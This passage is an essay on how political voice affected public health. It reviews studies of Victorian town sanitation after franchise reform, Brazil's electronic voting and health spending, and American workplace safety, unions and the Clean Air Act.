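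A second test is more convincing because Parliament rather than the towns changed the rules. Chapman uses house rents from 1866 to estimate how many of each town's voters were poor. He then makes a difference-in-differences comparison between towns where the reforms of 1869–78 increased the share of poor voters and towns where they did not. The two groups diverged after the reforms began, with taxes and spending growing more slowly where the poor had gained votes. Before the reforms, local authorities had decided which compounders could vote, so the test assumes that their decisions were unrelated to what councils would later want to spend. This is easier to believe because these authorities were separate from the councils.

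Evidence from a later reform supports the same conclusion. Chapman (2018), in *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure*, studied an 1894 law that brought one vote per household and the secret ballot to towns that did not yet have them. These towns then spent less on water and other infrastructure than towns that had become democratic earlier. The effect was strongest where power passed from the middle class to the poor.

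### Why poor voters might refuse a sewer

Chapman's explanation is that poor voters had better uses for the money. A household that cannot buy enough food gains a great deal from another shilling, so it may vote for low rates even if it understands how it would benefit from a sewer. A shilling matters less to a middle-class household, so it votes for the sewer.

For this to happen, poor households must bear the cost of the rates. Many poor tenants had landlords who paid the rates, and the housing market determined whether the landlords passed the cost on. In the model of Aidt and colleagues, the number of houses is fixed in the short run, so landlords bear the tax and workers want generous spending. In the long run, if the tax makes letting less profitable, landlords build fewer houses, rents rise, and workers bear the cost. Workers then want less spending than anyone else. The two studies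 disagree about workers' votes partly because they disagree about who paid. Chapman finds that spending fell when poor voters joined the electorate, so tenants probably did bear the cost, or at least expected to.

The fall might also have happened because poor men voted without much interest in municipal affairs, or because the parties organised them around other issues. Chapman compares both possibilities with political debates in local newspapers and prefers his own explanation. His explanation also fits a parliamentary committee's complaint in 1878 that small ratepayers did not use their power "upon very enlightened principles" and might bring sanitary improvements to a standstill. The committee's members were hardly neutral judges of small ratepayers, but the complaint shows that people at the time saw them as an obstacle.

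Chapman argues that if the poor side with the rich against higher spending, a rich minority that dislikes taxes has a reason to give everyone the vote at once instead of stopping at the middle class. He suggests that Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative politician who carried the Second Reform Act of 1867, may have reasoned this way about Parliament. The rich would then have extended the vote to avoid public works, rather than to obtain them as Lizzeri and Persico's theory holds. That theory is consistent with the rise in spending up to the 50% mark but hard to reconcile with the fall beyond it.

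Poor voters could reasonably choose food over sewers. The physician Thomas McKeown credited better diets with the fall in British deaths, and if he was even partly right, food also protected a family's health. Unlike a family's food, though, a sewer also protects the neighbours, because it keeps sewage out of everyone's water. Votes therefore gave the poor more of what they wanted, but not necessarily what would have saved the most lives in the town.

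### How Brazil lost the votes of the less educated

In the 1990s every Brazilian adult had the right to vote, and the law required most of them to use it. Yet in the 1994 state legislature elections, about 35% of the ballots in the average municipality did not count because they were blank or invalid.

The ballot paper was the main reason. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) describes how voters had to write down a candidate's name or five-digit number, guided only by printed instructions. The ballot had no room for a list of candidates. In 1998 a voter in the state of São Paulo had to choose one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature and one of 661 for the lower house of Congress, and also vote for a governor, a senator and a president. According to the 1991 census, 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note.

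The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a small screen and a keypad like a telephone's. The voter typed a number, the machine displayed the candidate's name, party and photograph, and the voter confirmed the choice or started again. The machine showed a warning if the number matched no candidate. It also presented the contests one at a time, so nobody could write a vote for Congress on the state ballot by mistake.

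According to Fujiwara, the authority mainly wanted faster and cheaper counting, and the machine's head designer called the drop in wasted votes a surprise. *The Rationale for E-voting in Brazil*, by NDI, an American organisation that supports democratic elections, instead lists the aims as less fraud in the tallying of results and easier access for voters. On either account, the poor had not won the machine by protest, and electoral officials rather than legislators made most of the important decisions. Brazil is therefore a cleaner test than most extensions of the right to vote, because public opinion is less likely to have caused both the new votes and the new spending.

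### Fujiwara's two steps

In 1998 there were too few machines for the whole country, so the authority supplied the largest municipalities first, down to a cutoff of 40,500 registered voters. It used registration figures from 1996 and announced the cutoff only in May 1998, so towns could hardly have manipulated their numbers. Fujiwara compares municipalities just above and just below the cutoff, using a regression discontinuity design. Just below it, about 78% of ballots for the state legislature were valid. The machines raised that share by about 12 percentage points.

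There was no such jump at the cutoff in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. Turnout did not change either, so the additional valid votes came from people who were already going to the polls. The gain was 15 to 18 points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 to 11 points in those with low illiteracy. Parties further to the left won a somewhat larger share of the valid votes.

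This comparison cannot show how the new votes affected health spending, because the 1998 elections chose state and federal officials, who govern municipalities on both sides of the line. The second step therefore compares Brazil's 27 states, relying on the order in which their voters received the machines.

If 80% of voters in one state live in municipalities above the cutoff, and only 20% in another do, the first state moves 80% of its voters to machines between the elections of 1994 and 1998, and the second moves 20%. The remaining voters switch between 1998 and 2002, 20% in the first state and 80% in the second. If the machines raise health spending, it should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. It is hard to think of another cause that would have favoured the same states in one period and disadvantaged them in the next. Richer or more urban states,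 for example, may well have had faster growth in spending throughout.

For each period, Fujiwara estimates how much each outcome rose or fell with the share of voters above the cutoff. If the machines affected an outcome, its estimates for the two periods should have opposite signs.

| Outcome, in percentage points | 1994 to 1998 | 1998 to 2002 | Combined effect of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
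| Valid votes | +9.2 | −11.1 | +10.2 |
| Health share of state spending | +3.9 | −2.9 | +3.4 |
| Seven or more prenatal visits, less educated mothers | +12.2 | −2.3 | +6.9 |
| Low-weight births, less educated mothers | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Low-weight births, more educated mothers | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate. This gradually raised the health share by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, an increase equal to 34% of the average share over the whole period. The average share rose from 7.9% in the 1995–98 legislative term to 12.3% in the 2003–06 term, so the machines would account for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

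Poorer voters had more reason to want spending on health care because they depend more on the public system, which is free to everyone, while richer Brazilians often use private doctors. State legislators can also direct money to it quickly. In São Paulo alone, they proposed 107 amendments to the 2002 budget that mentioned the Family Health Program, which sends teams with a doctor and other health workers into small communities to provide prenatal care and other services. Fujiwara does not have the records to show that the extra money went to these teams, but the programme's growth after 1998 fits his account.

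### How secure the Brazilian results are

The spending result is the firmest part of the study. It holds when Fujiwara leaves out four states that used machines everywhere in 1998, and when he allows richer, larger or more unequal states to have different trends. The share of spending that went to health was also not linked to the cutoff in periods when the voting method did not change.

The results for babies are less secure. The estimated fall in low-weight births is half a percentage point, from an average of about 7.7% among mothers who had not completed primary school. That is a meaningful drop, and doctors commonly use low birth weight as a sign of poor health. But when Fujiwara leaves out the four states, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although its size hardly changes. The estimated rise in prenatal visits is imprecise even with all the states included.

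Fujiwara detects a fall in low-weight births only among less educated mothers, as one would expect if public clinics were the cause. The estimate for more educated mothers is a slight rise, but its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one among less educated mothers. The contrast supports his explanation but does not prove that more educated mothers gained nothing. He also measures birth weight, not survival, so it is unknown how many children the voting machines saved.

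Fujiwara also checked municipal governments, which pay for health care too. They held elections in different years from the states, so he expected the voting machines to have no effect on their health spending, and he finds none. But Schneider, Athias and Bugarin (2019), in *Does enfranchisement affect fiscal policy?*, report that each extra percentage point of valid votes in state elections raised municipal health spending by 1.8%, which implies an increase of about a fifth for a 12-point rise. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because Fujiwara's margin of error for municipalities is too wide to exclude an increase of that size. If Schneider and colleagues are right, Fujiwara's check is less reassuring than he suggests, but there is more evidence that poor people's votes bring money to health care.

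Some of that money may have come from the federal government. *Electronic voting and public spending* (Schneider, Athias and Bugarin, 2020) uses the same population cutoff to study members of Congress. Each extra percentage point of valid votes brought a municipality 3.3% more from the federal budget, apparently because politicians noticed which places had begun to produce more votes. Experienced politicians responded more strongly than new ones.

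### When elections are not fair

A valid vote has little influence if someone else can add false ones. Schneider (2020), in *Free or fair elections?*, argues that the machines changed which kind of fraud worked best. Under the paper system, officials could add votes to the tally sheets after voting had ended. The machines made this much harder, but people could still vote more than once, which is known as ballot stuffing. Schneider finds that the number of registered voters grew faster in municipalities with machines than in those with paper, and takes this as a sign of ballot stuffing.

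He also finds that giving more poor people an effective vote does not necessarily raise public spending, and concludes that elections must be fair as well as open before politicians will answer to voters. Faster growth in registration is only indirect evidence of fraud, because honest voters may also have registered for other reasons. At the cutoff, Fujiwara finds no jump in registration as a share of population and little evidence of fraud. But the argument does not depend on how common ballot stuffing was in Brazil. The poor have leverage over a politician only if he would lose the election without their votes, and a politician who can manufacture votes has less to fear from them.

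Schneider's result also differs from that of his study with Athias and Bugarin, which found that municipal spending rose. Fujiwara's study, like Schneider's, detected no change in total spending, but the share spent on health rose, so the poor could have redirected the budget without enlarging it.

### Women mayors and child deaths

Voters can also change policy by electing different people. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020) followed 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015 in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*. Over that time, deaths before age five fell from 25.1 to 13.6 per thousand births, and the share of municipalities with a female mayor rose from about 4.5% to 9.7%.

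Child mortality was lower when a municipality had a woman as mayor than when the same municipality had a man. The article gives the difference as 0.027 percentage points, or 0.27 deaths per thousand births. Hessel and colleagues read similar coefficients elsewhere as percentages, which would make the difference 2.7%, or about half a death per thousand. Both figures are small compared with the fall of 11.5 per thousand. Mortality was also lower where women held at least 20% of a state's seats in its legislature or in the federal Chamber of Deputies.

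The Family Health Program and Bolsa Família, which pays poor families who send their children to school and to health checks, may explain part of the link between women in office and child survival. Both public programmes had higher coverage under women mayors, and deaths were lower where coverage was higher. When the researchers adjust for coverage, the link becomes slightly weaker, as one would expect if the programmes accounted for some of the effect and other factors for the rest.

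This is weaker evidence than Fujiwara's. Child deaths were falling throughout Brazil while the number of women mayors doubled, and the main estimates do not adjust for nationwide changes in each year. Hessel and colleagues adjust for them in an additional check and report that their conclusions hold. A town that elects a woman may also be changing in other ways that help children, though Hessel and colleagues cite a quasi-experimental study in which Brazilian towns with women mayors had more prenatal care, less corruption and more money from the federal government.

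These results concern women in office, whereas Miller's American results concerned women as voters. If both hold, women's political power can help children through voting or through holding office. Hardly any poor people could hold office in Victorian England, because they could not afford to serve as councillors until long after they could vote for them.

### Who paid for the spending

When the poor gained votes, Victorian towns spent less on sanitation, while Brazilian states spent a larger share of their budgets on health. One explanation is that a Victorian ratepayer who voted for a sewer paid for it with money that could have bought food, whereas a Brazilian who voted for a legislator with plans for a clinic was asking the state to spend its existing money differently. Chapman makes the British half of this argument, but neither he nor Fujiwara compares the two countries, so this explanation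 of the contrast is an interpretation.

In Brazil, Fujiwara finds no clear effect on total state spending. Besides health care, the only spending category that changed detectably was administration and planning, which shrank. Poor voters therefore gained health care without an obvious rise in taxes. Miller finds the same pattern in American state budgets after women gained the vote.

Poor Brazilians also seem to put immediate needs first. A summary from J-PAL, a poverty research network, describes work by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn in which parents chose between extra income and free tutoring for their children. Parents who had first received 10 reais would give up about 24 reais for the tutoring, while those who had received 210 would give up about 39. According to the summary, the parents with less money did not necessarily care less about education, but they had more urgent uses for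 cash. This is close to what Chapman supposes about Victorian tenants, yet the evidence comes from the country where poor people's votes raised health spending. A difference in who paid therefore seems a better explanation than a difference in national character.

One finding counts against the interpretation. Schneider and colleagues report that each extra point of valid votes raised municipal taxes by 2.6%, and also raised spending on health and education. If poor households paid much of that tax, they behaved differently from Victorian tenants. If it fell mainly on businesses and the owners of valuable property, poor voters were supporting services that others paid for, and the interpretation still holds. Evidence on who paid the extra tax would do much to settle the question.

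Other differences between the two cases could also explain the contrast. A pregnant woman can use a clinic within months, whereas a sewer takes years to build, and Victorian tenants who moved often might have left before it reached their street. Rich Brazilians could leave the public system for private doctors, so spending on it went largely to the people who had gained votes, while a Victorian sewer served rich and poor alike. Brazilian voters could also choose parties that promised to help the poor. A comparison of only two countries, a century apart, cannot show how much each difference contributed.

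The British result is consistent with the argument from political voice, which does not claim that votes are enough on their own. But bad drains harmed poor tenants most, and according to Chapman's evidence, many of them voted to keep local property taxes down.

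## Unions, liability law and inspection in the fall of deaths at work

Victorian tenants could vote to keep the rates down, but their employers decided whether the machines they worked at had guards. For much of the industrial era, a worker's death cost an employer very little. Work has since become far safer. In the United States, unions, government inspectors and laws that made employers pay for injuries all put pressure on employers. Workers also grew richer, and presumably less willing to risk their lives for a wage. The pressure from unions, inspectors and laws came largely from political voice, but higher incomes could have protected workers who never voted, sued or organised.

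Industrial work was very dangerous in the early twentieth century. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology and industry, cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics report that put deaths in iron and steel in 1907 at about 220 per 100,000 full-time workers. At that rate, a man who spent forty years in the mills had about one chance in twelve of dying there. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, use Oregon accident records that give about 190 deaths per 100,000 workers in manufacturing. Coal mining was worse, at around 520 deaths per 100,000. Their paper implies this rate by reporting that a 20% rise in it meant one more death for every 965 men in an average working year.

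Coal mining is now much less deadly. In *Coal Mine Safety*, the Stanford law professor Morantz (2013) studied American underground bituminous (soft) coal mines from 1993 to 2010. Her counts of deaths and working hours imply about 45 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. The two coal figures are rough and do not cover exactly the same kinds of mine, but the risk seems to have fallen by about nine-tenths.

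### When a death cost half a year's pay

An injured worker in 1900 could sue his employer for negligence. The law required employers to take "due care", which some legal scholars interpret as a duty to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would probably prevent. Strict enforcement of that duty would have given employers good reason to fence off their machines, but an employer could usually avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the worker was partly to blame.

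Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment. Fishback and Kantor find that families who were paid received about one year's earnings on average. Counting the families who got nothing, the expected payment for a death was about half a year's earnings. According to the *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, American industry developed its methods with little regard for safety because accidents were so cheap.

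The cost of going to court protected employers too. In *Nonfatal Accident Compensation and the Common Law*, Kantor and Fishback (1995) found that injured workers in Michigan between 1896 and 1903 were more likely to receive compensation if their injuries were severe enough for the expected court award to exceed their legal costs. A man who lost a fingertip might have had a good case and still got nothing. The right to sue is a form of political voice, but it gave him little leverage if his employer knew he could not afford to use it.

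Suppose a factory can install machine guards that cost $50,000 a year and prevent one death every two years. An owner who cares only about profit will buy them only if a death costs the firm more than $100,000. If a death costs $20,000, the guards save the firm an average of $10,000 a year, and he does not buy them. If a death costs $200,000, they save an average of $100,000 a year, and he does, even though his motives and the danger of the machines are the same.

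Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states passed workers' compensation laws, which required employers to compensate workers for injuries that arose out of their employment, whoever was at fault. New Jersey's law of 1911, which many other states copied, gave a dead worker's family 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks. For a man on the national average wage, that was $6.67 a week. The full 300 weeks of payments were worth about $1,840 at the time of his death, or two and a half years' earnings. In most states, the payments were worth between two and eight years' earnings. Under these laws, a death cost an employer at least four times as much as before, and about sixteen times as much in the most generous states.

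Most of this money would not have encouraged safety if every employer had paid the same insurance premium, because an insured owner whose premium stays the same after an accident saves nothing by preventing one. But insurers in the early twentieth century charged dangerous firms more, to some extent. Some inspected mines or reviewed their accident records and offered lower premiums to the safer ones.

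Workers' compensation laws were only partly a victory for workers, because many employers and insurers had campaigned for them too. This makes the laws a weaker example of political voice than a measure that workers forced on united and unwilling employers. Still, employers fought hard to limit benefits to two-thirds of earnings, so they did not simply get the laws they wanted.

### Why machines became safer and coal mines did not

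If employers respond to the cost of a death, fewer workers should have died once the laws took effect, and outside coal mining this seems to have happened. Fishback and Kantor describe a 1976 study by Chelius, who used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940. He counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, because 87% of them happened at work. These deaths fell both after workers' compensation laws and after earlier employers' liability laws, which kept the negligence system but weakened employers' defences.

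The evidence for compensation laws is not conclusive. Buffum reanalysed the same data in 1992 and got the same result with Chelius's method, but with other methods he found a smaller fall that he could not distinguish from no effect. He also found that railway accidents declined after a 1906 federal law weakened employers' defences on interstate lines.

In coal mines the laws had the opposite effect. Fishback compared death rates in 23 coal states between 1903 and 1930, taking account of safety regulations, the price of coal, the use of cutting machines and strikes. The death rate was 20% higher where an employers' liability law was in force and 28% higher under workers' compensation. Buffum, using an independently assembled sample, found similar increases of 25% and 19%. Better reporting might explain some of the increase, but deaths are hard to conceal.

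Fishback and Kantor attribute the increase to how miners worked and were paid. A miner was paid by the ton of coal he loaded, often in a remote part of the mine, so he earned less if he stopped to prop up the roof. Under the old law, his family would probably get little if the roof fell on him, because the employer could blame him for not propping it. After the reform, his family would get compensation even if he had been careless, so he had less reason to stop. Economists call this moral hazard: people take more risks when someone else will bear more of the loss.

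The mine owner now had a reason to prevent the accident, but doing so would have been expensive because he would have had to employ many more supervisors to check the roof in every room. A mine foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty men, whereas a factory foreman could see sixty in about two hours. A factory owner could also put a guard on a blade once and leave it there, but a mine roof needed constant attention. Mine owners did train miners in safety and set up first-aid teams, but they found it cheaper to pay for the deaths than to do more to prevent them.

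Fishback and Kantor are too confident when they say that the laws certainly did not make miners worse off. They reason that miners chose to give up some safety for higher earnings. But a miner who hurries may also endanger the men working near him, who did not make that choice, and his family may well prefer having him alive to receiving several years of payments.

Owners sometimes made mines safer out of self-interest. British coal lay deep and was expensive, so owners wanted to extract nearly all of it, and they used waste rock to hold up the roof while they did. This protected British miners whether or not anyone considered the value of their lives. American mining, by comparison, was more dangerous.

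### What workers would pay for safety

Whether American miners would have worked more slowly if they had been richer depends partly on how much pay they would have lost by doing so. Boal (2018), in *Work intensity and worker safety in early twentieth-century coal mining*, followed about 500 mines and estimated that a 10% increase in the speed of work led to about 5% more deaths. From this he calculated that miners would have had to give up about $400,000 in earnings, in 1921 dollars, for each life they saved by slowing down.

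Boal compares this with the value of a statistical life, a measure of how much money people will give up to reduce a small risk of death. The guards in the factory example reduce each worker's yearly risk by one in 2,000. If each of the 1,000 workers would accept $20 a year less in pay for the guards, together they would give up $20,000 to prevent half a death, which makes the value of a statistical life $40,000. Boal thinks miners' own value was probably below $400,000. On that view, they hurried because slowing down would have cost them more than the added safety was worth to them, not because they failed to understand the danger.

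Higher incomes could have made work safer without political voice. If the factory workers become richer, each might give up $60 a year for the guards. The firm then buys the guards without any law or union, because they cost $50,000 and let it cut wages, or avoid raising them, by $60,000. A firm that refuses has to pay a wage premium for risk, the extra pay that persuades people to do a dangerous job. This premium should rise as workers become richer, because another dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

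Wages seem to reflect the compensation workers can expect after an accident. Fishback and Kantor found that in three dangerous industries, when workers' compensation benefits rose, employers passed some of the cost on to nonunion workers through lower wages, but were less able to do so with union workers. If wages adjust for compensation, they may well adjust for danger too, so it would be wrong to credit politics with the entire fall in deaths.

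But workers could not always buy the protection they wanted, even if they had the money. Fishback and Kantor compared 7,475 working-class families around 1918. Families whose expected accident benefits were $7.15 higher, about half the average, saved roughly $8 to $12 less. In the study's model, families able to buy as much accident insurance as they liked at a fair price would have saved more when benefits rose, because they would have felt richer. The fall in savings therefore suggests that many families had been saving for an accident because they could not get enough insurance. Insurers found it hard to judge individual workers' risks, and only about 10% of the families had accident insurance. The new laws gave families protection they had been unable to buy.

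Safety equipment raises a similar problem. A miner cannot buy his own share of a ventilation system, and he may not know how dangerous a mine is until he works there.

### How a union lets miners refuse

A mine owner can fire and replace one miner who refuses to enter a dangerous part of a mine, but replacing all the miners at once is much harder. An agreement between coal operators and the United Mine Workers of America, the main American miners' union, allowed a safety committee at each mine to shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. That section then produced no coal until the owner dealt with the danger. The committee could also carry out its own inspections and accompany government inspectors, so a miner worried about the roof did not have to confront the owner alone. The miners' leverage depends on the owner needing them, so it may not last once machines do the work.

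Some evidence suggests that unions saved lives even before strong federal regulation. Boal finds that the union reduced deaths in early twentieth-century mines with little effect on the speed of work. Slowing down would have cost miners a great deal of money, and the union apparently found other ways to make mines safer. Morantz describes several studies, including the earlier *The Effect of Unionism on Accidents in U.S. Coal Mining, 1897-1929* (Boal 2009), as showing that unions in this period did not harm miners' safety and may have improved it.

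Morantz's own study gives the clearest figures. It compares union and nonunion mines using nearly 39,000 quarterly observations from 2,645 underground mines. After adjusting for size, age, productivity, location, mining method, previous penalties and other differences, she found that union mines had about 24% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and about 65% fewer deaths. With the margins of error, the reduction ranges from 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries and from 29% to 83% for deaths.

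The range for deaths is wide because only 353 miners died in eighteen years, 75 in union mines and 278 in nonunion mines. If the estimate applied equally to every nonunion mine, unionising them would have prevented between 80 and 230 of the 278 deaths. That may be too many, since nonunion mines tend to be small, and Morantz finds no clear reduction in traumatic injuries among the smaller half of mines. She suggests that a union in a small mine may struggle to run an active safety committee or send someone on every inspection.

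Union mines also reported about 35% more injuries of other kinds, such as those caused by repeated movements. A difference in reporting is a more likely explanation than unions making some work more dangerous. A nonunion miner may keep quiet about a bad back because he fears for his job and because it is difficult to prove that work caused it. A union may encourage him to report it, or even to exaggerate. Deaths and amputated fingers are hard to hide, so Morantz reasonably puts more weight on those.

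A harder problem is that union mines might have been safer even without a union. Most researchers expect the opposite, since miners in dangerous mines have more reason to join a union, and in that case Morantz's estimates of the union effect are too low. But owners who spend least on safety may also be the best at keeping unions out, which would make the estimates too high. Union miners were also somewhat older and may have been more experienced. One check is to compare the same mines with and without a union, using the 164 that gained or lost one during the study. Deaths in these mines were about 62% lower while they had a union, close to the main result, but traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, which could be chance. Morantz distrusts these figures because more than half of the mines had also gone through a major disruption, such as a new owner or a sudden halving of production,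 at about the same time.

The benefit seems to have come late. Morantz finds little difference in traumatic injuries between union and non-union mines from 1993 to 1998, but a reduction of more than 30% in union mines after that. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no reduction in injuries or deaths, although the union already had safety committees and miners already had a strong federal safety law. Some of those studies relied on poor records. But when Morantz applied one of their methods to her own data, she got results similar to her main ones, so the method alone probably doesn't explain why the earlier studies found no benefit.

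Her preferred explanation is that the union needed time to train people. Relations with employers were bitter in the 1970s, with 414 strikes at bituminous mines in 1978 alone. After Rich Trumka became president of the union in 1982, it put more money into training safety committee members, and by about 1990 it was running local programmes. The evidence for this explanation is thin and comes partly from interviews with union officials. If it is right, miners, like the women who kept the vote after 1929 but lost the Sheppard-Towner programme, had a formal power that did not protect them until they were organised well enough to use it.

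Unions inside the mines cannot explain most of the long fall in deaths. Only 18.4% of underground bituminous mines had a union in 1993, and only 8.9% did in 2010. Morantz's figures imply about 56 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers in nonunion mines, roughly a tenth of the rate for coal mining in the early twentieth century. New technology surely accounts for part of this fall, but nonunion miners may also have benefited from what union miners achieved in politics. Organised labour played a major part in passing the Coal Act of 1969, which led to comprehensive federal enforcement of safety rules in every American coal mine. A comparison between union and nonunion mines does not capture any lives that this law saved in both.

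### Inspectors and the cost of a safer mine

Inspectors matter because a rule that nobody checks is easy to ignore. American states began to regulate safety in mines and factories in 1869 (Fishback 2006, *The Irony of Reform*). Today the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration may fine a mine owner who breaks the rules. Like compensation, a fine makes danger more expensive for the owner, but he may have to pay it before anyone gets hurt.

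Workers often influence how strictly inspectors enforce the rules. Using a regression discontinuity design, Sojourner and Yang (2014) compared workplaces where a union had narrowly won an election to represent the workers with workplaces where it had narrowly lost. In a preliminary version of the study, they found that union victories led to more safety inspections, more inspections with a union representative present, and higher penalties, even though workers had the same right to an inspection whether the union won or lost.

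Inspectors were also stricter with union coal mines. In the early 1980s, they inspected union mines more often and for longer than nonunion mines, gave them less time to correct violations, and imposed higher penalties. Morantz reports that differences in inspection hours and fines persisted between 1995 and 2009. But the unions' own work inside the mines probably contributed more than stricter inspection to the lower number of deaths in union mines. The difference in enforcement was greatest in small mines, while the difference in safety was clearest in large ones. And in the 1980s, when inspectors already treated union mines more strictly, researchers found no safety benefit. Inspections may still have made both kinds of mine safer.

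Lutz, Burgess and colleagues (2015) note that accident rates in underground coal mining have dropped substantially since 2000, while inspections and fines have risen dramatically and productivity has fallen. Stricter enforcement could explain the drop in accidents, but so could safer methods or the closure of dangerous mines. To examine the trade-off between safety and productivity, the team looked at mines near the site of a disaster, where another accident would be more costly for the owner. In the second year after a disaster, productivity in these mines fell by 11%.

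Unions could also reduce output. Boal (2017), in *The Effect of Unionization on Productivity*, followed West Virginia mines from 1897 to 1928, most of which gained or lost a union at some point. Unionization made little difference to productivity before 1914 but lowered it by 5–10% after that. The reduction persisted in mines that later lost their union, and there is no evidence that safety measures caused it. But if even part of it came from measures that reduced deaths, an owner who wanted only more coal would have had no reason to adopt them until miners or the law forced him to.

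## Regulation and the cleaning of American air

Miners could withhold their labour, but people who live downwind of a steel mill usually don't work there, so they lack that leverage. If political voice protected their lungs, it probably did so through laws that limited what the mill could emit. Alternatively, growth may have cleaned the air without much help from politics, as people became richer and machines improved. In the early 1990s, economists found a pattern that seemed to support this more hopeful view.

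### The environmental Kuznets curve

As a country gets richer, some kinds of pollution first rise and then fall. Economists call this the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested that income inequality follows a similar path. The best-known evidence comes from *Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger, 1994), which compared air and river pollution in countries with different incomes. For most pollutants, the environment got worse at first and then better, and the turning point usually came before income reached $8,000 per person. The paper found no sign that the environment deteriorates steadily with growth.

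Economic growth increases pollution if nothing else changes, because more output means more smoke. But a richer economy may also shift from steel towards services, and steel mills may find ways to emit less per ton. Pollution falls when these changes cut emissions by more than the extra output adds.

According to *Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us* (2018), one of the two dominant explanations for why methods get cleaner is that a clean environment is a luxury good, so people will not give up other consumption for it until they are fairly well off. Chapman gave much the same explanation for why Victorian tenants preferred food to sewers. But unlike most luxuries, a household cannot buy clean air for itself without leaving town.

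In the 1995 version of their study, Grossman and Krueger found that pollution rose and then fell as incomes grew on 12 of 14 measures of air and water quality, but warned that "there is no reason to believe the process is an automatic one." They suspected that the strongest link between income and pollution was political, because richer citizens demanded stricter standards and governments responded. In *Income, inequality, and pollution* (1998), Torras and Boyce built on this suggestion by asking whose demands governments respond to.

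Their theory is that a government acts as if it were adding up everyone's gains and losses from a polluting activity, but gives more weight to the powerful. It allows the level of pollution that maximises

Σ pᵢ × bᵢ

where bᵢ is person i's net benefit from the activity (negative for those it harms) and pᵢ is that person's power. Suppose that a mill owner saves $100,000 a year by not filtering his smoke, which costs each of 200 neighbours $1,000 in illness and dirty washing. If everyone has equal power, the sum is $100,000 − $200,000, and the government orders a filter. If the owner has three times the power of a neighbour, the sum is $300,000 − $200,000, and the smoke continues.

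Nobody can measure power directly, so Torras and Boyce used literacy, political rights and civil liberties, and income inequality as stand-ins. In countries with incomes below $5,000 a head, each extra point on a twelve-point scale of rights was associated with about 5 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air, compared with an average reading of 33. More rights were also associated with less smoke, fewer heavy particles and cleaner rivers, and literacy showed a broadly similar pattern. Once the equation included these measures of power, income no longer had a detectable effect on smoke or heavy particles. In richer countries the results for rights were weaker, and in one case more rights were associated with more pollution. Income inequality had mixed effects in both groups of countries. Barrett and Graddy (1998), in *Freedom, Growth, and the Environment*, likewise found that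 civil and political freedoms improved some measures of pollution but not others.

These results fit the explanation from political voice, but they are weak evidence for it. Torras and Boyce had only one rights score for each country, so they could not remove lasting differences between countries, as Miller did for American states. The 1,188 readings of sulphur dioxide came from at most 42 countries, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The pollution readings also run from 1977 to 1991, while the rights scores describe 1995. A country that held its first free election in 1990 would therefore count as free throughout, including in the years when it was a dictatorship.

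The curve in which pollution rises and then falls with income comes mostly from comparing rich countries with poor ones, which does not show what any one country will do as it grows. Estimates of the turning point for local pollutants range from $7,300 to $18,000 per person, according to the International Growth Centre's review *Is green growth possible?*. Torras and Boyce point out that pollution often starts to rise again at high incomes. They estimate that sulphur dioxide does so at around $15,000, and Grossman and Krueger's estimates show the same pattern for eight pollutants. Part of this may come from the choice of equation, since a cubic curve that rises and then falls will usually rise again at some point. A country can also clean its own air by importing steel instead of making it, which moves the pollution elsewhere. A law with a known date in a single country is a better test.

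### Infant deaths and the Clean Air Act

Before 1970 the federal government left air pollution largely to the states, few of which imposed strict rules. Richard Nixon signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on the last day of that year, eight months after the first Earth Day demonstrations. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then set ceilings for common pollutants. For airborne particles, the ceiling was a yearly average of 75 micrograms per cubic metre, with a separate limit for the worst days. Where pollution exceeded these limits, states had to set emission limits for existing plants and make any plant that expanded install the best available pollution-control equipment. In areas that met the limits, existing plants faced almost no restrictions.

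*Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970* (Chay and Greenstone, 2003) compares counties above the ceiling with counties below it. Particle levels moved in parallel in the two groups from 1969 to 1971. Between 1971 and 1974 they fell by 20 micrograms in the counties above the ceiling and by 3 in those below it, and two-thirds of the larger fall came in the first year. Such a quick fall is plausible because sales of the main device for removing particles from factory smoke doubled to $100 million in 1971, and a factory that ordered one that year could be running it in 1972.

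Infant deaths followed the same pattern. In 1972 the dirty counties had about 82 fewer infant deaths per 100,000 births than they would have had without the Act, or roughly 1,300 fewer deaths in all. The individual estimates range from 53 to 116, or a 3–6% fall in infant mortality. Most of the children saved would have died within a month of birth, which suggests the smoke harmed babies in the womb. Deaths from accidents and homicide, which cleaner air should not prevent, showed no link with the regulations.

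To check whether the dirty counties were improving for other reasons, Chay and Greenstone looked at 176 counties with particle levels fairly close to the ceiling. Those just above it resembled those just below it in income, race and earlier infant mortality, yet their air improved more and fewer of their infants died. The evidence from later years is less convincing, because infant mortality fell faster in the clean counties between 1972 and 1974, and changes in the two groups' populations explain only some of this reversal.

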